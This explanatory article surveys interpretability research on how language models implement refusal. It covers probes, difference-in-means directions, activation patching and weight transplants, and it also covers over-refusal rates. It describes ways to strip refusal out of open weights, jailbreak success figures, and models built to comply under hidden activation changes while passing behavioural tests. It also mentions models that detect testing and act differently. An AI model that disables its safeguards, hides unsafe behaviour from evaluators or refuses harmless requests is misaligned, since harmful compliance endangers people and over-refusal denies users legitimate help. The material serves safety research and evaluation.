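# Where refusal is located inside language models, why it fails, and how it can be hardened

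## What a refusal is inside a model, and why testing from outside is not enough

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what a user has asked. Companies train their chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse those that would help someone do harm, such as planning a fraud or making a weapon. Refusal is one of several safeguards against harmful help, but it does not hold reliably. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, reports that one crowd-sourced effort in 2025 collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models.

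Researchers can study refusal from outside by sending a model many requests and scoring the replies, which takes little more access than an ordinary customer has. They can also examine the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Researchers use this second approach, called white-box analysis, to find which internal signals, components and weights produce a refusal.

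### From the request to the first word of the answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" therefore starts with the choice of a single token, "I", over alternatives such as "Sure" and "Here".

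The probabilities come from a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models. A transformer turns each token into an activation, a long list of numbers, and then revises that list in a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

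Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Researchers call this activation the residual stream because every layer adds its output to it. The attention part of a layer takes positions 1 to $i$ as input because its many attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the activation of one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, researchers can split the final activation into the contributions of individual components and see which ones made "I" more likely than "Sure".

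Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's turn. The template tokens after the request are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, but their activations differ because the attention heads at those positions can draw on the whole request.

In a request for an email that tricks a pensioner into giving up her bank password, the words "email", "pensioner", "bank" and "password" are each harmless. The harm lies in how they combine, and only positions late in the text can draw on all of them. The activation at the last post-instruction token then sets the probabilities for the first token of the reply, which is why Arditi and colleagues concentrate their analysis on the post-instruction tokens. For some newer models that write out their reasoning before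 they answer, Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, also took measurements after the reasoning, just before the first visible token of the answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model's tendency to refuse comes from training, mostly the later part, and not from a built-in list of forbidden topics. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and declines some of them.

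*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with the replies the developer wants, including refusals, and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. A reasoning-augmented version adds a written argument about whether the request is safe before each decision. Preference optimisation uses a better and a worse reply to the same request, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for the kinds of replies that people have rated highly.

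These methods all work on the text that the model produces and don't specify how the network produces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to find the mechanism of refusal after training, even when they wrote the training data themselves.

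Trained refusal is also distinct from the classifiers and rules that a company may place around a model. An input filter checks the request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Either can stop an exchange in which the model would have complied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growing use of systems that combine a safety-trained model with such filters. A user who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. The only refusal left is then the one trained into the weights, which the user can also tamper with.

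### Two errors that pull against each other

A model that has learned to refuse can fail by harmful compliance, answering a request it should have declined. A jailbreak is an input written to cause this, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully under a given attack. The opposite error is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a frozen computer process.

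Nguyen and colleagues measured both errors on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used 2,000 harmful prompts in adversarial wording and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
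| Base model | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Preference optimisation stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemma, but the model also refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on Llama cut the attack success rate by less than 8 points and multiplied over-refusal by ten, so the model refused most of the harmless prompts while still answering nearly half of the harmful ones. It may have learned to react to alarming words more than to harm, though the percentages also fit other explanations.

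### What outside tests leave open

Suppose someone presents the request for the fraudulent email as part of a short story, and the model writes the email. The fictional frame may have hidden the harm, so that the activations look much as they would for any piece of fiction. The developer then has to improve recognition, for instance by training on examples of the same harm in many disguises. Alternatively, the activations may mark the request as harmful, as they do for the plain version, but too little of that signal reaches the later computation that makes "I can't" a likely opening. Teaching the model to spot disguised harm would then add little, and the developer has to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal instead. An outside test shows the same harmful request and harmful answer in both cases. A developer who has only the transcript will probably add it to the training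 data and hope that the fix carries over to other stories.

Weng and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they used internal signals to score recognition of harm and the push towards refusal separately. Some jailbreaks left both scores weak. Under others, recognition held up better, but the push towards refusal was weaker than for harmful requests that the model correctly declined. They then used the two scores to decide when to insert a safety reminder before the model answered. Across eight models, this gave a lower combined rate of jailbreaks and false refusals than using either score alone or the fixed reminders they tried for comparison. This is modest evidence, from one method, that knowing why refusal fails helps to fix it.

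*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) notes that standard attack benchmarks establish whether an attack succeeds, mainly by analysing pairs of prompts and responses. Success is harder to score than it looks. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", but a reply without one can still be gibberish, so they also run a classifier that looks for harmful content. Other groups define success differently, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that such inconsistencies make claims of robustness hard to compare.

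Testing from outside also has a coverage problem, because a prompt can be almost any text of almost any length. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling alone cannot cover this space efficiently, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator uses. Barez and colleagues add that a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. They also argue that two models with the same outputs can rely on quite different computations, one robust and one brittle.

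Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built such pairs. They started from three chat models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to keep refusing in ordinary use but comply when someone made a small, fixed change to its activations. In tests from outside, the copies were at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests, and neither group was consistently more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The researchers then searched for small changes to the activations that would produce compliance. The changes they found produced harmful answers on 54 to 86% of prompts in the copies and 3 to 48% in the originals, while random changes of the same size produced them on at most 12%.

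The experiment shows that models like the copies can exist, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces them. Still, the upper end of the range for the originals means that at least one unmodified model was itself fairly close to complying. The experiment also shows that white-box methods can miss the difference between the originals and the copies. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to tell refusals from compliant answers in the original models. The probe gave the copies practically the same scores, and the difference appeared only when the team changed the activations.

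### Whether publishing the findings helps attackers

Knowing where refusal is located in a model also shows what to attack. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that carries refusal in 13 open chat models. They used it to design a change to the weights that removes most refusals with little effect on other abilities and is simpler than earlier methods. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of the field.

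The reply to this objection is that the attack requires the weights, and people who had the weights could already train refusal away, as several groups showed in 2023. Customers of a closed model do not have its weights, and people who attack closed models do not need them. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models against widely accessible jailbreaks in the areas of weapons and cyberattacks, and several fell short of the minimal standard it proposes. The result from Arditi and colleagues is also useful to a company about to publish weights, which ought to know how easily a stranger can remove the refusal. They offered it as a contribution to the debate over releasing weights.

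This answers most of the objection for models whose weights are already public, but not all of it, because more people can use a simpler attack and nobody can withdraw a method or a set of weights once it is published. The case for open publication would be weaker for a finding that helped people write better jailbreaks for closed models.

### Who gets to look inside the leading models

Outside researchers cannot examine the inside of a closed model unless its developer lets them. Official bodies have begun to treat that as a problem. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) commits the companies that sign it to give evaluation teams adequate access. "As appropriate", this includes activations, logits and gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes inside the model. It also includes the version of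 the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must get adequate access on the same terms, and the tests must cover how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. Signatories must also consider and protect against the security risks of this access.

How much access evaluators get depends on how "as appropriate" is read, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not spell out what suitable access means in practice. They propose three levels: black-box access to outputs, grey-box access to some internal signals and to fine-tuning, and full white-box access. They would consider white-box access for models that bring a step change in capability, or where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Because leaked activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, they suggest that evaluators work either through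 an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers or on the developer's premises. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also holds that high-stakes questions may call for grey-box or white-box access, and finds that outsiders often get only an interface to the outputs, at the developer's discretion.

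The *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It is much less positive about interpretability, the attempt to explain what goes on inside a model. Some leading developers now use interpretability to supplement their evaluations, but the document says it is unclear how competitive newer techniques are with simple baselines. These two judgements are compatible because part of the value of white-box access lies in stress tests that require no theory of how refusal works, such as fine-tuning a model to see how soon its refusals fail.

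### What small open models can and cannot show

Because access is limited, most published work on how refusal works uses models that anyone can download and run on modest hardware. The largest model that Arditi and colleagues examined has 72 billion parameters, the largest in the study by Weng and colleagues has 27 billion, and many papers stop below 10 billion. The leading commercial models are far larger and have had more elaborate safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that findings about where refusal is located apply to particular model families and do not establish that a model is safe overall.

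Some results recur wherever researchers have looked. Arditi and colleagues found the direction they describe in all 13 of their models, across a fortyfold range of sizes. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions, and in every pair post-training strengthened the contribution of the MLPs to refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adds a little evidence from closed models by describing monitors that read the internal signals of Google's Gemini, although monitoring a model is a different task from explaining its refusals. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* estimates that open models trail the closed frontier by only 3 to 12 months, but this is limited support for extending the findings to closed models, because the open models nearest the frontier are mostly not the ones in these studies.

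Findings about the finer details of refusal often don't carry over, even between small models. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the same training methods to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size, the layers and components that mattered for refusal differed between models. The position of a particular layer or attention head is therefore a poor basis for guessing about a larger model. A pattern that has held in every family and at every size so far supports a reasonable guess, but someone with access to the larger model still needs to check it.

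## How researchers test whether refusal depends on a part of the model

Many signals inside a model differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers, because those requests usually also differ in topic, vocabulary and tone. To show that refusal depends on a signal, researchers therefore have to change it and see whether the model still refuses. The tests below start with reading signals, then move on to changing them, and finally to moving trained weights from one model into another.

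### Reading a signal with a probe

A linear probe takes the activation $x$ at one layer and one token and turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on activations from labelled requests, then try the probe on new ones. If it sorts them correctly, the activation contains information about harm that a simple formula can extract. The model may still not use that information, so a successful probe doesn't show that refusal depends on it.

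*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures this gap for a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing that many random features flipped 1%. In the small networks of *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares could read the target variable but pointed in directions the network did not use. Penalizing large weights, with the penalty's strength tuned by how well interventions worked, mostly fixed this.

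*Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned the probe into a causal test by removing the decodable property and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Removing one direction is often not enough, since other directions can carry the same information. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fits a probe, removes the direction it identifies, and repeats.

### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

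Difference in means finds a candidate direction without fitting a classifier. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

$$r = \text{mean(harmful)} - \text{mean(harmless)}$$

Arditi and colleagues computed $r$ from 128 requests of each kind at every layer and every post-instruction token, which gave them a set of candidates to test.

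Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands, with a harmful mean of $(4, 3, 1)$ and a harmless mean of $(1, -1, 1)$. The difference between the means is $r = (3, 4, 0)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A new request has the activation $x = (5, 0, 2)$. Its projection on $\hat{r}$, meaning how far it extends in that direction, is $\hat{r}^\top x = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0 \times 2 = 3$. The projections of the harmful and harmless means are 4.8 and −0.2, so the new request lies between them, closer to the harmful mean.

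The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets. If the harmful requests mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, part of $r$ will reflect the topic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Even then, the two sets may differ in how blatant the harm is.

### Adding and removing the direction

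Once they have a direction, researchers can intervene on it. Addition pushes the activation towards the harmful side, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$x' = x + r \qquad\qquad x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

In the toy example, addition gives $(8, 4, 2)$ and raises the projection from 3 to 8. Ablation subtracts $3 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0)$ and leaves $(3.2, -2.4, 2)$, which has a projection of 0. The third number stays at 2 because the third component of $\hat{r}$ is 0. Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at a single layer but ablated its direction at every layer and token, so that no later component could write it back.

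If ablating the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, the direction was *necessary* for those refusals. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, it is *sufficient* to cause refusal in that setting. It is *specific* to refusal if changing it doesn't affect other behaviour. One of these properties doesn't imply the others. Deleting an early layer might stop every refusal by reducing the output to nonsense, which would make the layer necessary but not specific. A vector that makes the word "I" more likely could trigger "I can't help" without playing any part in how the model normally decides to refuse.

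Arditi and colleagues used all three criteria to choose among their candidates. To score refusal quickly, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a model's refusals and converted the total $P$ into log-odds:

$$M = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

A positive $M$ means that a refusal is more likely than not. The researchers looked for the direction whose removal lowered $M$ most on harmful requests. On harmless requests, adding the direction had to raise $M$, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They also excluded directions from the last layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from producing its usual opening word.

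The addition test shows that a direction can cause refusal, but not what the direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding a harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding a separate refusal direction made it refuse all of them. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what their direction does, and accept that it might represent something like "danger".

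Ablation also has a weakness, because it sets the projection to zero, which may be far from the values that harmless requests produce. In the toy example, zero is near the harmless mean. But if the harmful and harmless means had projections of 10 and 5, ablation would push the activation well beyond what harmless requests produce, and the change in behaviour might be a side effect of that. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore measures how the effect varies with the size of the deletion.

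### Swapping activations between two requests

Activation patching avoids arbitrary values by copying an activation from another run of the same model. Take a request for an email that tricks a pensioner into giving up her password, and another for an email that reminds her to keep it secret. Researchers run the harmful request and save its activations. They then run the harmless request, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the value saved from the harmful run. If the model now refuses, that output was sufficient to bring about refusal for this pair. Copying in the opposite direction tests necessity, since the harmless value may break the refusal of the harmful request. The effect of a patch is

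$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $\delta$ is the difference between the copied value and $a$, and $M$ is a score such as the log-odds of refusal.

The two ways of copying can give opposite results for the same component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with a small circuit in which components A and B both feed into C. The same example can be applied to refusal.

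| How C combines A and B | Copy the "harmful" value of A alone into the harmless run | Copy the "harmless" value of A alone into the harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No refusal, because B is missing | Refusal breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Refusal appears | Refusal survives, because B is enough |

In the second case, A and B can each cause refusal alone, so a researcher who tested only for necessity would miss both. Patching C, which is downstream of both, would work either way. Path patching is a finer version that changes only what one component passes to another, so researchers can tell whether A affects the output directly or through C.

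The choice of requests determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while swapping in those from an Italian translation locates the parts that handle the language. Likewise, a pair of password emails can show which components respond to the difference between tricking and reminding, but not which components respond equally to both.

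### A faster estimate, and when it goes wrong

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component and every pair of requests. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads in each has 1,024 heads, so testing them all on 256 pairs would take over 260,000 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from the gradient of the score, written $\nabla_a M$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta^\top \nabla_a M(a)$$

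One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the estimate for every component at once. The estimate assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a tiny one, which is often false. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects.

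Errors that hide an important component are more serious. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. An attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token will barely react to a tiny change, although a full patch could redirect it. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects for the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few exact patches. These can correct much of the error when it is concentrated in a few components, as in one test on GPT-2 where four components accounted for 80% of the total.

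Nguyen and colleagues combined the two methods in their comparison of refusal training. They patched whole layers exactly, used the fast estimate to rank the attention heads, then patched the MLPs and the top-ranked heads exactly. This protects against false positives, but it would miss a head that the estimate wrongly ranked low.

### Moving weights from one model to another

All the tests so far change activations while a model runs. To ask which weights hold what safety training added, researchers can take two models with the same architecture, one with that training and one without, and build a hybrid:

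$$\theta_{\text{hybrid}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's weights, and $m$ is 1 for each weight copied from the safety-trained model and 0 for the rest. If the hybrid model refuses requests that the base model answers, copying those weights is enough to cause the refusals.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, did this with two pairs of models and found that refusal depended much more on MLP weights than on attention weights. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, up to 30 from each benchmark, and read all the answers themselves. This selection fixes the base model's score at 0% and the safety-trained model's at 100%, so a hybrid's score measures how much of that gap the copied weights close, not how often the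 hybrid would refuse harmful requests in general.

A successful transplant is strong evidence about the copied weights because the two models share everything else. A failed transplant is weaker evidence because the copied weights learned to work alongside other weights that the hybrid lacks, and Zong and colleagues found that adding more safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusal. The pair must also match closely. If the safety-trained model also had extra instruction training, the hybrid may refuse partly because it follows instructions better.

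### What to compare the result with

A large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter its output, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions and a probe direction fitted to shuffled labels each left at least 29 of 30 refusals in place. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) uses the same control in a study of how models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, and also regenerates the unmodified replies under identical settings. When the intervention targets a group of components, the control is a random group of equal size. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) requires this control for every claim of localisation, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to sets of autoencoder features.

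Removing the refusal direction from a random group of components can fail to suppress refusal even when removing it from many other groups would succeed. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding control. They first found a set of components in which removing the direction was enough to suppress refusal, then removed it only from the components outside that set. This had almost no effect in two of their four models and a noticeable effect in the other two, where the outside components evidently carried some of the signal. They claim only that the set is sufficient, and leave open whether a smaller one would also work.

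To check that a change affects only refusal, researchers test the modified model on ordinary tasks. Arditi and colleagues gave their modified models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and checked the models' predictions on harmless requests. Such tests can rule out broad damage, but they would miss a narrow side effect on an untested subject.

### Components that make up for each other

When researchers remove one component, others sometimes take over part of its work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this for factual recall, where ablating one attention layer made another compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 points to the score of "I", other components add back 1.4 when it is removed. The score falls by only 0.6, so ablation shows less than a third of the head's contribution.

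Models can partly recover when a component is removed, and some of this recovery comes from rescaling. Transformers rescale activations before each component receives them, so removing one contribution can enlarge the rest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes a recovery of around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, to this rescaling. Backup components also contribute. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), backup heads in GPT-2 responded more strongly as the researchers removed more of the main heads, while random heads did not change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes instead that some of this apparent repair comes from counterweights that were already active in the intact model.

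Refusal shows similar behaviour. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found that features critical to refusal became active again when researchers removed a distinct earlier feature. Testing components one at a time will therefore understate the importance of some of them. Testing every combination is impractical because even the smallest model in the study by Siu and colleagues has 27 components before the layer they examined, which can form over 134 million sets. They instead started with all the components and discarded them step by step, which may not find the best combination.

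### Scoring refusals and choosing prompts

Even a perfect intervention gives a misleading result if researchers score the replies badly. Arditi and colleagues show a reply that opens with a stock refusal and then outlines the harmful plan. In another case, a model asked for proof that the Earth is flat agreed to help, then explained that the Earth is round. A search for refusal phrases would wrongly count the first reply as a refusal and the second as compliance. Scoring replies with a list of harmful words can do worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives an example of a proper refusal that scores 30 for harm because it contains words such as "illegal", while a dangerous answer without any listed word would score 0.

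A second language model acting as judge can also mislabel replies. *INSEP* (2026) compared a judge with phrase matching on 500 harmful prompts, and the two agreed on 88% of replies from one defended model and 65% from another. The judge labelled one reply a refusal even though it explained how to steal a neighbour's Christmas decorations. Phrase matching is less reliable for models that reason before answering, according to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026). A result is more convincing when researchers score refusal and harmful content separately and read at least the replies where the two scores conflict.

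Results can also change with the prompts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), patching placed a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. Zong and colleagues found that the ranking of weight blocks by apparent importance varied with the benchmark. A claim about where refusal is located therefore needs evidence from several sets of requests, including some that weren't used to find the location.

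### Does finding the place show where to intervene?

Knowing where refusal is located may not tell a developer where to change the model to strengthen it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact in a model did not show where to edit it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate each fact, they added random noise to the subject's name, restored the clean activations a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer.

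The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding where each fact was located raised this to 94.8%. In other variants, including erasing and strengthening facts, location never explained more than an extra 3.2%. The researchers suggest that information accumulates across layers, so an edit in one place can override what the model has stored elsewhere. They conclude that where a model carries information and where best to change it are different questions, not that the locations were wrong.

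Later results for factual knowledge are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that location tracked editing success almost perfectly across the layers of LLaDA, but that the relationship varies between models. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that location added little to predictions of an intervention's outcome, while a weak trial intervention predicted the results of stronger ones well.

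Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raised the reverse problem, that a successful edit may be weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. They revisited an experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. With the original method, the chosen heads did far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each group, random heads often worked just as well. When they edited single heads, five of 24 picked at random matched the effect of training the whole model. Random heads can therefore do worse in a control test simply because the researchers did not optimise the edit for them.

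Wang and Veitch showed that edits in many places can produce truthful answers. This weakens arguments that editing a part is sufficient to change behavior more than it weakens arguments that the part is necessary. They did not test which heads the unedited model relies on, a question that ablation addresses more directly. The evidence from Arditi and colleagues includes ablation, and their claim that removing a direction suppresses refusal can hold even if edits elsewhere would also work.

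The objection by Hase and colleagues matters more for defences. If a developer freezes or reinforces only the layers where refusal appears to be located, later training might still override refusal by changing other layers, just as edits to other layers could change facts. Refusal may behave differently from factual recall, but a developer can find out only by testing the defence on those layers and, for comparison, on others.

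## The direction in activation space that carries refusal

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had used preference optimisation for safety training and others only fine-tuning, so the finding doesn't depend on one training method.

Later researchers agree that this direction strongly affects refusal, but dispute that it is the only one that does. The number of directions matters because an attacker has only one thing to break if refusal depends on a single direction, whereas a model that relies on several might keep refusing when one of them fails.

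### What removing and adding the direction did

Arditi and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to choose the best of their candidate directions, then tested it on 100 separate harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these. When the researchers ablated the direction, the models refused fewer of them, and a safety classifier found harmful content in many more replies.

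The researchers tested addition on 100 everyday requests that the models would normally answer. Adding the direction made the models refuse these too. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" because the poses can strain the body. This fits the researchers' caution that the direction might represent danger, which then leads to refusal.

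Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them to make the removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues measured the effect on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78 to 84% of them, compared with 7 to 10% before the edit. For the Llama-2 models, the result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before the conversation. The edited models gave harmful answers to 61 to 80% of the requests without a system prompt, but to only 4 to 23% with Llama-2's default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. Written instructions evidently still stopped many harmful answers after the edit, so the direction does not account for every way these models refuse.

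The edit had little effect on general ability. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a test of school mathematics. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was an exception. Scores on it fell consistently, from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama-3 70B and from 55.4% to 51.9% for Yi 34B. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The drop could therefore come from the loss of refusal or from something else the researchers removed with it.

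Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best. Their result doesn't establish whether a better direction exists or whether other directions also carry refusal.

### Measuring from the harmless average instead of zero

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, address the weakness of ablation noted earlier, that a projection of zero may be far from what harmless requests produce. They propose that refusal is an affine function of the activation, which means a linear function plus a constant. The constant sets the point from which to measure refusal, and they use $\mu$, the average activation on harmless requests. Their edit is

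$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top x) + \hat{r}(\hat{r}^\top \mu) + \alpha r$$

The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third moves the activation to where the harmless average lies along the direction, and the last moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from there to the harmful average.

In the toy example from the previous section, the harmless average had a projection of −0.2, the harmful average 4.8, and a new request 3. The affine edit moves the new request, like any other, to −0.2 when $\alpha = 0$ and to 4.8 when $\alpha = 1$. Plain addition adds 5 to every projection, so it would move the new request to 8, well past the harmful average, but a request that started at −0.2 only to 4.8.

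Marshall and colleagues tried the edit on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than addition alone. A low $\alpha$ made Llama 3 8B answer both harmful and harmless requests, and a high $\alpha$ made it refuse both. The control was imperfect, since the best values for this model were about −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. The researchers suggest that their direction may have been slightly wrong, or that the edit did not fully erase the information about refusal.

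Their clearest evidence comes from a recurrent model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, but it wrote coherent text under the affine edit. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, also found in small early experiments that setting the projection to zero damaged performance, so they used the harmless average instead. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also finds support for an approximately affine account, in the changes to activations that training on refusals would produce.

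The affine account still involves only one direction, but it changes what researchers should count as removing that direction. It also implies that they should not treat a model broken by ablation as evidence about refusal. The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied kept most of their abilities under plain ablation, which sets the component along the direction to zero, so zero was presumably close enough to the models' normal range.

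### A cone of directions

Subtracting averages gives one direction for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether quite different directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started with a random direction and used gradients to improve it for necessity, sufficiency and little effect on harmless requests, which match the criteria Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidates.

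Ablating the resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating those from difference in means, and had fewer side effects. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8% on TruthfulQA when unmodified, 63.3% with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 67.9% with the new one ablated. Across the models, the drop in TruthfulQA score was 40% smaller on average with the new directions. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from how they chose the direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

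Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe these regions as cones. A cone starts from $N$ basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all at right angles to each other, and contains every combination of them that uses no negative amounts:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

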